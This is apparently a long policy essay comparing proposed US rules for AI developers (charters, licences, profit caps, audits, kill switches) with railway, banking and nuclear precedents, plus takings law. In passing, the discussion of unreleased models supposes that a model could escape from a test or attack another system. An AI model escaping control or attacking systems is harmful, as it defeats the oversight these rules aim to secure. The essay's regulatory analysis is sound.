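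In late 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explored ending the nonprofit's control. AI researchers and legal scholars protested to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce a nonprofit's stated purpose. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control but its for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Frazier reports that former employee Page Hedley and other critics objected that the new structure dropped the limit on investors' profits.

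OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, the right to appoint its directors, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

The nonprofit is better off under the new terms if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse off if it does extraordinarily well. For illustration, we can assume that the old caps would have let investors receive $1 trillion in total, and ignore the warrant and any new shares.

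| Total paid out to owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 per cent of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was meant for the case in the last row of the table. The company removed the cap while it was still losing money, before it had profits large enough for the cap to apply. No statute required the cap, so whether OpenAI kept it depended on a negotiation between the company, its investors and two state officials.

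### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. It measures profit as a share of world economic output, so the thresholds rise with the economy. Its illustrative sliding scale works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit within its band. The dollar figures below assume a world output of $100 trillion.

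| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Up to $100 billion | None |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | Above $10 trillion | 50 per cent |

A company earning $2 trillion would give away $9 billion from the second band and $200 billion from the third, in total about a tenth of its profit. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made about $160 billion in 2022, one of the largest annual profits any company has reported, and would have owed around $600 million.

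This design avoids two of the railway problems. Nobody has to value the company's property, because the base is a published economic statistic. The company also keeps at least half of every extra dollar. Padded costs remain a problem, since a company could shift profits to an affiliate that had made no promise. Enforcement is an even harder problem. OpenAI's cap was also a promise made in advance, and it lasted six years. A company earning $2 trillion a year would have good lawyers, a great deal of political influence, and good reason to fight over $209 billion.

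### What a limit would catch while developers lose money

Independent AI developers have run at large losses because they spend heavily on training each model before it earns anything. A recapture clause like the one from 1920 would collect nothing from a company running at a loss. But the size of a loss depends partly on how the company counts its training costs.

An imaginary developer has $30 billion of revenue and spends $15 billion on running its models for customers and $25 billion on research and training. If it counts all of that spending as a cost of the current year, it loses $10 billion. If it treats the $25 billion as an investment and writes it off evenly over three years, only $8.3 billion counts in the first year, and it makes a profit of $6.7 billion. Three years may be too long for a model that falls behind its rivals within a year. British railways faced the same accounting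 choice about repairs in the 1860s.

An annual limit would apply in the first good year, even if past losses had left investors far short of recovering their money. A limit on total returns, like OpenAI's, lets them recover it first.

A profit limit based on invested capital would give an AI developer an incentive to buy more chips and build more data centres than its work required, because computing power is its largest investment. This Averch-Johnson incentive would work against efforts to slow frontier development.

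AI companies could also easily pad their costs. Microsoft has been a large investor in OpenAI and a major supplier of its computing power, so a limit on OpenAI's profits alone would still let money flow to Microsoft through the price of computing. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which could spread the costs and revenues of AI across search, advertising and cloud services. Alphabet already combines its accounts for ordinary business reasons, unlike the O'Fallon, which wanted to combine two railways' accounts to hide an excess.

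A levy on revenue would avoid most of these arguments, as the freight surcharges did. But it would take money from companies making a loss and burden newcomers with thin margins the most.

### Whether prices are the main danger

Parliament and Congress responded to passengers' complaints about railway fares, but customers of AI companies have less reason to complain about prices. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) between November 2022 and October 2024. A price ceiling set in 2022 at half the going rate would have been more than a hundred times the market price two years later. The newest models cost much more than $0.07 per million tokens, and an AI agent working for hours uses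 many tokens, so a customer's bill can rise while the price per token falls. Even so, it is hard to find an AI company with a monopoly like that of the only railway between two towns.

The harms that people fear most from AI would also fall largely on people who are not customers. A cyberattack using a model does the same damage whether the attacker paid $20 or $200 for access, and cheaper access may let more people use the model. A profit limit does not make a model safer to release. On this view, a government with limited time and political support should use them for testing, security and control over release.

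That case is strong for today's market, but it depends on competition lasting. A developer whose models did most of its own research might pull so far ahead that rivals could not catch up. It could then raise prices, or keep its best model for itself and compete with its former customers. The second practice would not show up in its published prices. Profits as large as those the Windfall Clause addresses would also give a few owners political power that price regulation could not remove.

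If a rule for such profits is worth having, governments have good reason to make it early, as Parliament did for new railways in 1844. Investors give up little by agreeing to share a profit they think very unlikely, but a company that already has the profit has a strong incentive to resist. A government can raise taxes later without the company's agreement, and some proposals would share the profit through taxes paid in stock or through public funds, but a dominant company would lobby against those measures too.

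Early rules go out of date, however. Few railways ever reached the 1844 threshold, and the 1920 plan relied on a railway monopoly that trucks were about to break. A threshold tied to world output would stay useful longer than a fixed percentage or a price per token, and accounting rules would stay useful longer still. Congress could now require developers to report training costs on a common basis and disclose what they pay affiliates and investors for computing, and set the rate later. Switzerland likewise put its railways' accounts in order before buying the lines.

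## Operating conditions, renewal and revocation in AI charters and licences

A government that wants a say in which AI models a company releases needs to set operating conditions, because a profit limit only governs what the company earns. It must also be willing to impose a penalty when the company breaks those conditions. In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed a federal charter for every AI company. According to her office's announcement, the charter is modelled on national bank charters and on the federal testing of nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

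### The national bank charter

Five or more people can apply to form a national bank. They send a business plan covering at least three years to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury. The OCC asks whether the founders know banking law, whether the managers have relevant experience, and whether the bank will have enough capital for its planned business. It must also expect the bank to be profitable and run safely. The public can comment, and the OCC aims to decide within 120 days.

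A successful applicant first gets preliminary approval, often with special conditions such as extra capital. It then has 12 months to raise its capital and 18 months to open. The OCC gives final approval once it has checked that the founders did what they promised. The founders must apply separately to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for deposit insurance.

Once the bank is open, examiners inspect it at least once a year, or every 18 months if it is small and healthy. At the largest banks they work on site all year. They read loan files and internal records that outsiders never see, and grade the bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on areas such as its capital, loans and management. The bank may engage only in banking and closely related business. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 similarly restricts the bank's parent company, which generally cannot own shops or factories.

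Short of closing a bank, the OCC can order it to stop a practice, fine it, or remove its managers and ban them from banking. Since 1991, if a bank's equity (what it owns minus what it owes) falls to 2 per cent of its assets, the OCC has normally had 90 days to put it in receivership. Congress added this rule because regulators had let failing savings institutions stay open in the 1980s, which made the eventual losses larger.

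In a receivership, the FDIC takes control at once, often on a Friday, and tries to sell the deposits and loans to another bank by Monday. Shareholders are paid last and usually get nothing. The bank can challenge the receivership in court, but only after it begins and within 30 days. Revoking a charter as punishment for breaking the law is slower, because the OCC has to sue and a federal court has to find that the directors knowingly broke banking law.

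National bank charters no longer expire. The National Bank Act of 1864 limited them to 20 years. Congress allowed 20-year extensions in 1882 and 1902, lengthened the term to 99 years in 1922 and made charters permanent in 1927. By then, examiners had been inspecting national banks for sixty years, so the government lost little control by ending renewals.

### The civil nuclear licence

A nuclear licence covers a particular reactor at a particular site. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company traditionally needed a construction permit and then an operating licence from the federal regulator, which since 1975 has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The company submitted a preliminary safety analysis for the permit and a final one for the licence. The regulator's engineers reviewed each application, an independent committee of reactor experts advised on it, and opponents could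 ask for a hearing.

Under this procedure, a company could spend billions building a plant without knowing whether it would be allowed to run it. So since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined licence, which approves construction and operation together and lists the checks the finished plant must pass before loading fuel. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for combined licences for two new reactors in March 2008 and got them in February 2012, after a review of nearly four years. Construction took longer, and the first reactor began commercial operation in July 2023.

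The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at operating plants. An owner can change a plant without permission if the change stays within the plant's written operating limits and increases the risk of an accident no more than minimally. Other changes need a licence amendment. AI developers modify their models constantly, so a licence for models would need a similar rule for which changes require permission. The NRC can also add new requirements to existing licences, but it has to show that a new requirement would make the plant substantially safer and justify its cost, unless basic safety depends on the requirement.

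A reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. Congress chose 40 years for financial and antitrust reasons, not because of how fast reactors wear out. An owner that applies for renewal at least five years before its licence expires keeps that licence until the NRC decides, so a slow review cannot force the plant to close.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can revoke a licence if the owner made a material false statement, broke the licence terms, or turns out to have a plant that the NRC would have refused to license. It can also suspend operation instead. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner kept its licence, replaced senior managers and retrained its staff, and the NRC let the reactors restart in 1989.

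The two systems differ mainly in what the regulator approves. The OCC approves the people and the money behind a bank, and the bank can then make ordinary loans without asking permission for each one. The NRC approves each reactor before it runs. Jayapal wants both kinds of approval for AI companies.

### The National AI Charter Act framework

Jayapal released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026 but has not introduced it as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes its main terms. Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company valued at $1 billion or more. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which would also oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Charter fees would fund the Authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general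 would advise it. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

Having Congress approve the largest AI companies one at a time would revive the method that legislatures used before general incorporation laws. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States this way in 1816, for 20 years. The bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, applied for renewal four years early, in the election year of 1832. Congress passed the renewal, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed it, and the charter lapsed in 1836. During these years the bank lent money to members of Congress and paid Senator Daniel Webster, one of its main defenders, as its lawyer. An AI company facing a vote every ten years would have similar reasons to seek influence with members of Congress.

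Congress could also have too many charters to vote on. In 2025, CB Insights, a company that tracks start-ups, counted 498 private AI companies worldwide worth at least $1 billion. If a fifth of them wanted to do business in the United States, Congress would have about a hundred charters to consider. The Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024 passed 274 laws.

The framework does not define "AI company", so nobody can say how many businesses it would cover. Companies can also use a legal definition to avoid regulation, as some did in banking. From 1970 federal law defined a bank as a business that both accepted deposits repayable on demand and made commercial loans. In the 1980s retailers and brokers opened "nonbank banks" that did only one of these, which exempted them from the rule against combining banking with commerce. Congress closed the gap in 1987 but let many existing nonbank banks continue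 operating.

A chartered company would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. Its executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that it was meeting its safety and compliance duties. Its board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board. The company would also have to recognise unions and bargain with its workers.

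Outside directors have a poor record of controlling a determined majority. Congress put government directors on the Union Pacific's board (five from 1864), but the railway still overpaid Crédit Mobilier, a construction company owned by its leading shareholders. The quarterly certificates look more useful, because an executive who signs a false one risks prison whatever the rest of the board wants.

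The framework would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal aims to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. Chartered companies would have to stay out of search and social media, and could not own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The framework would also ban shared directors, cross-holdings of shares and exclusive bundling deals.

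It does not explain how these rules would apply to particular companies, but on a plain reading they would break up several. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, runs a search engine and trains its Gemini models. Amazon also rents out computing power and trains its own Nova models. Microsoft would probably have to sell its stake in OpenAI. An independent developer would lose some of its richest investors and could not build its own data centres, so it would still have to rent computing power.

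Congress tried a similar separation on the railways. In 1906 it barred them from carrying most goods they produced, because railways that owned coal mines could favour their own coal over their rivals'. The Supreme Court ruled in 1909 that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, which left a large gap in the rule. Jayapal's ban on cross-holdings would close the equivalent gap for AI.

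Before release, companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval. Government officials and certified nonprofits could also test systems already in use. Companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order. The shutdown could stop a model running on the company's own computers, but not a copy of the weights that somebody else had downloaded or stolen.

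Jayapal argues for the charter in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026). She would ban any model that could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. Read literally, the crime criterion would rule out almost every capable model, since a fraudster can use any of them to write a convincing email. The Authority would have to decide how much help with crime to allow, and the ban's effect would depend mostly on that decision.

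Companies that broke their charter or endangered the public would "get shut down", and executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences. Other federal, state and local laws would still apply. A Monopoly Data Tax would take back some of what big technology companies have earned from personal data and pay it to all Americans.

The framework also includes "AI bonds", which Broadband Breakfast groups with the framework's provisions on data and workers. In licensing, a bond is usually money or a guarantee that a company provides before it starts work and loses if it breaks the licence conditions. American coal mine operators, for example, must post one to cover the cost of restoring the land. If AI bonds worked the same way, the Authority would have a penalty between a warning and closure, and victims would have money to claim even if the company went bankrupt.

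Jayapal's article does not propose a right for the government to buy a chartered company, and it offers companies little in return for the charter's duties. A national bank gets access to the Federal Reserve and freedom from some state laws, and its founders can choose a state charter if they prefer. An AI company would get permission to do what it can already do without a charter. Whether Congress can impose such terms on existing companies is a constitutional question. There is also a political problem, because a company that gains nothing from a charter has good reason to oppose it.

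### Narrower plans in Congress and from Anthropic

Dayen (2026), in *Organized Money*, described "AI regulation fever" in Congress, with ideas ranging from a ban on superintelligence to self-regulation like that of banks. Most of the bills would regulate dangerous models without changing who owns the companies or sits on their boards.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, a legal research group, it would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, and turn it into something close to a regulator. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that private auditors would assess each large developer twice a year, and whenever CAISI's director asked. The auditors could refer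 violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. These rules would expire after three years. The draft would also bar states, for three years, from regulating how AI systems are built, although Broadband Breakfast reported that states could still regulate how people use them.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July, grew out of that draft. The July text sets the same threshold as California, 10^26 computing operations, and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The regulator could adjust the threshold by rule as the technology changes (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The largest developers would each hire a government-licensed auditor with access to unredacted records at any time (Office of Rep. Trahan,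 *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development or use, according to BillTrack50.

Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable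 steps. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and the talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Other members wanted stronger powers. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow a dangerous model. They proposed it days after OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest, by requiring approval before any release of an advanced model.

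In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| Plan | Who it covers | What starts a review | Who decides | Sanction | Status in early December 2026 |
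|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | An audit every six months, or a request from CAISI | Auditors report to CAISI; attorneys general can sue | Civil penalties | Discussion draft; its ideas on frontier AI went into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with audits for the largest | Continuous audit, with urgent risks referred within 72 hours | Secretary of Commerce | Emergency order suspending or restricting a model | Introduced in July, since revised |
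| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Not settled | The government, with a right to go to court | Release blocked | Talks had stalled by late September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Top AI companies | The government considers a model too dangerous | Department of Homeland Security | Order to shut down or slow a model | Introduced in summer |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Every planned release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval | Introduced |
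| Amodei's outline | Frontier developers | Risky training, or a much stronger model | The government | Training blocked | Company proposal |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills as of 4 December: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden many of them. Jayapal also wants to leave state law alone.

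*A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) includes a Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, a response to complaints about data centres' energy and water use and their costs to nearby communities.

The plans differ most in what happens if the regulator does nothing. The MONITOR Act bars a company from releasing a model until the regulator approves it, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows the release unless the regulator issues an order. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay safe models under the MONITOR Act and let unsafe ones through under the FRONTIER Act.

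Whether a plan covers unreleased models also matters. A developer can use a powerful model in its own research for months before selling it, and in that time the model could escape from a test or attack another system. A licence required only for release would come too late to prevent either. The July FRONTIER Act and Amodei's outline would both let the government intervene during development.

### The licensing that critics say already exists

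While Congress debated, the Trump administration began deciding when companies could release their models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. Obernolte and Trahan describe the order as asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a 30-day review (*America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

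*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the review soon became compulsory in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive technology from going abroad. A model that anyone can use online is also available abroad, so export controls can take it off the market at home.

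On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said the company had planned to open the model to everyone but had limited the launch at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for future reviews but did not publish it.

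The left-leaning think tank is strongly critical of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It objects instead to letting one person decide in secret. It points out that the White House could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model and approve a rival's. The administration was already in court trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so Anthropic had reason to doubt that officials would treat it impartially.

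OpenAI could have refused the government's request, since the order gave no power to compel it. Its compliance is therefore weaker evidence of a licensing system than a formal refusal of permission would be. But the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it waited for approval. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

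As a licensing system, the June order lacks most of the safeguards that banks and nuclear plants can rely on. A bank charter applicant can read the entry tests beforehand, and a reactor owner can ask for a hearing. The order's category of "covered frontier models" has no fixed boundary, because it includes any model that matches or exceeds the best available at the time. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. A duty to treat customers equally, such as the one the 1844 Act imposed on railway telegraphs, would also help.

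According to Hashim and colleagues, the administration went further in the autumn, when a White House body called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A draft of the Great American AI Act had proposed much the same requirement in June, but Congress had still not passed the act.

### Would licensing keep out newcomers?

A licence costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion, 1 per cent for one with $500 million, and half for a start-up with $10 million. The narrower bills deal with this by exempting smaller developers, but Jayapal's framework would cover companies of every size.

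American trucking shows how far licensing can restrict entry. From 1935, new interstate carriers generally had to convince the Interstate Commerce Commission that the public needed their service, and established carriers could object. After Congress relaxed the rules in 1980, the number of licensed carriers rose from about 18,000 to more than 40,000 in ten years. A safety licence need not depend on whether the market has room for another company, as trucking licences did. But under Jayapal's plan, Congress could apply that test to an AI company unless the law set out the grounds for refusing a charter.

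Banking is a less clear case. The number of new American banks fell from over 100 a year before the 2008 financial crisis to almost none afterwards, and many bankers blamed tighter regulation. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014) that at least 75 per cent of the fall would have happened anyway, because low interest rates and a weak economy made banking less profitable. The cost of computing power already keeps most newcomers out of frontier AI, so a licence would matter more to the few that found a cheaper way to build frontier models.

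### Would the companies capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the phrase to describe Amodei's plan. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors, and that control over who can enter the market is one of the things they most want from the state.

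In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who became US attorney general the next year, advised a railway president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for government supervision of railways, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

How a regulator is funded can make capture worse. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings institutions, depended on fees from the companies it supervised. One of them, Washington Mutual, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. A Senate investigation later found that its fees had made up 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. Congress abolished the agency in 2010. Jayapal's Authority would also depend on fees, and AI has far fewer large companies than banking, so losing one could leave the Authority short of money. Congress could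 avoid this by funding the Authority from general taxation, although a hostile Congress could then underfund it.

Private auditors have an even more direct conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them, as it would under the July FRONTIER Act. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to get a government licence and would forbid them to misrepresent their findings. Having the regulator assign each auditor and set the fee would be safer still.

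The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, would have a similar conflict of interest.

Sacks's charge against Amodei is only partly convincing. A wait of 60 to 90 days would hurt the leading developers most, including Anthropic, but resident evaluators and risk assessments would be a greater burden for smaller rivals. A company's support for a rule is a reason to check whom the rule would hurt, but many good safety rules have had industry support.

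### Would reviews take too long?

A four-year review like Vogtle's would be too slow for a model that may fall behind its rivals within months. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to speed up nuclear licensing too, by setting a deadline of no more than 18 months for licensing a new reactor.

If a model leads the market for four months, a 30-day review takes up about a quarter of that time. The developer would lose less if the review ran alongside its own final testing. GPT-5.6 went from limited to broad release in 12 days, so officials can act quickly when they want to, though nobody outside the government knows how thorough they were. A licence law could set a deadline for reviews and exempt minor updates, much as the NRC exempts minor changes to a nuclear plant. It is harder to decide what should happen if the deadline passes without a decision. Automatic approval would give developers a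 reason to submit complicated models late, but without it the deadline would have little effect.

### Would anyone dare revoke a licence?

Revocation may do so much damage that regulators never use it. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted failing to stop Mexican drug traffickers from laundering money through its American arm. That arm could have lost its national charter if convicted, but the Justice Department settled for $1.9 billion instead of prosecuting. Lanny Breuer, the head of the department's criminal division, said that charging HSBC would almost certainly have led to the loss of its American banking licence and would have destabilised the whole banking system.

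A government would hesitate in the same way before closing an AI developer whose models ran in hospitals, banks and its own classified systems. Jayapal's announcement promises "serious, mandatory consequences" for charter violations. These may make the problem worse, because an official who knows that finding a violation will close a company has a strong reason not to find one.

Suspending a single model is easier to contemplate, and the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and the export controls of June all take this approach. The company can go back to an earlier model, keep its staff and fix the fault, much as Peach Bottom's owner did. Customers lose some capability but not the whole service. Suspending a model will not help if the problem is the company itself, for example because its executives lied about test results. Banking law allows regulators to remove a bank's managers or have a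 receiver run the business until the receiver finds a buyer, and temporary public control could serve the same purpose for an AI developer.

Bank regulators also have the 2 per cent rule, which obliges them to act even when they would rather wait. An equivalent for AI would be difficult to write, because a bank's equity is a single figure that accountants calculate in a standard way, whereas estimates of a model's danger depend on which tests are run and how hard the testers try. Congress could still attach automatic consequences to plain facts, such as a missed audit, a false certificate or the release of a model without the required tests.

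## Imposing terms on companies that already exist

A railway promoter could not start work until the legislature granted him powers, so the legislature could attach terms to the grant. An AI developer's founders need no such grant and can start hiring after filing a short certificate under a state's general company law, usually Delaware's. By the time Congress debates a charter, the company already has shareholders, customers and models.

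Victorian MPs were reluctant to change the terms even of companies they had created. Bailey quotes Lewis Dillwyn, an MP and Great Western director, who argued in 1870 that shareholders had invested under conditions Parliament had set, and that adding new liabilities would be wrong. The 1844 Act similarly exempted older railways, although no British court could have stopped Parliament from including them. American courts can stop Congress from imposing new terms on existing companies, and their decisions since 1819 show roughly when they would.

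### Charters and the reserved power

George III chartered Dartmouth College in 1769 under a board of twelve trustees. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature renamed it a university, raised the number of trustees to twenty-one and gave the state a say in choosing them. The old trustees sued, and in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that the charter was a contract, and the US Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", so New Hampshire could not rewrite the charter without the trustees' consent.

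Justice Joseph Story wrote in a separate opinion that a legislature could avoid this by reserving the power to change a charter when it granted one. States soon began reserving this power, first in individual charters and then in general laws, as Massachusetts did in 1831. Delaware's corporation law still makes every later amendment to that law part of each company's certificate of incorporation. Delaware could therefore try to add duties for AI developers incorporated there. But a company can reincorporate in another state, as Tesla did in 2024, and Delaware depends heavily on the fees companies pay to stay.

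Congress used a reserved power of its own against the transcontinental railways. It had lent them bonds due in the 1890s, and they were paying dividends instead of saving for the debt. In 1878 it ordered the Union Pacific and the Central Pacific to set aside up to a quarter of their net earnings each year in a fund at the Treasury. The companies objected that this changed their bargain. In the *Sinking Fund Cases* (1879) the Supreme Court upheld the order by six votes to three, relying on the clauses that let Congress amend the Pacific Railway Acts. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that Congress could make new rules for the future, including rules on how the companies prepared to pay their debts, but could not undo completed transactions or cancel contracts.

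The money in the fund still belonged to the railways and went towards debts they already owed. Taking the railways themselves at a low price would have been a very different amendment. *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1882) shows the limits of outright repeal. Massachusetts had abolished a Boston freight railway's charter and authorised another company to take over its tracks. The Court allowed the repeal, but said that the property the old company had acquired still belonged to its shareholders and creditors. Under this principle, if Congress revoked an AI company's charter, the company would lose its permission to operate, but the government would not gain the model weights.

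Congress did not charter OpenAI or Anthropic, so it has no reserved power over them. It can still regulate them under its power over interstate commerce, and the ban on impairing contracts binds only the states. The main obstacle is the Fifth Amendment, which requires due process and just compensation.

### What the government has to pay for

Pennsylvania chartered the Monongahela Navigation Company in 1836 to build locks and dams on the Monongahela River and collect tolls from boats. In 1888 Congress authorised the government to buy or condemn the company's Lock and Dam No. 7, and ordered that the price exclude the value of the right to collect tolls. This term was close to Britain's "then value" rule for tramways, except that Congress imposed it decades after the company had started work.

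In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court rejected the rule. Justice David Brewer wrote that the right to collect tolls made up much of the property's value, so the government had to pay for it as well as for the works. He added that Congress can choose what property to take, but the courts determine just compensation. A statute can therefore offer a price set by formula, but it cannot force an owner to accept less than just compensation.

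An AI developer has no government toll right, and most of its value lies in its staff, methods and customers. American courts generally refuse to award compensation for lost goodwill when the government takes only a building, but they are more willing to do so when it takes over the business. In 1942 the army took over a laundry in Omaha, kept most of the workers and washed soldiers' clothes there until 1946. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the owner could claim for the customer routes it lost during that period. A government that took over a developer and kept it running could expect a similar claim.

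A president also needs a law that authorises taking private property. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills hours before a planned strike. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The decision would stop a president from creating a purchase option over AI companies by executive order, but it would not prevent Congress from creating one by statute. The question of price would remain.

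### Terms attached to permission to sell

Congress might avoid paying compensation by forbidding frontier AI development without a charter, then making the terms a condition of the charter. Good precedent supports the ban. Peter Mugler's brewery in Kansas fell in value from $10,000 to no more than $2,500 when the state prohibited alcohol in 1881. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because it had stopped a use it considered harmful and had not taken the brewery for itself.

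The harder question is what the government may demand for lifting a ban. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the company objected to a law on pesticides. To sell one, it had to send the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data, which had cost it more than $23.6 million to produce. The agency could use the data when considering rivals' applications and could publish some of it. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property, but its answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted them:

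| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Could its use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Limited protection on published terms | No, if the agency kept to those terms |

From 1978 on, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to apply anyway. Congress could likewise require test results from any developer that wants to release a new model. Its legal position would be weaker if it published documents that developers had already handed over under a promise of secrecy.

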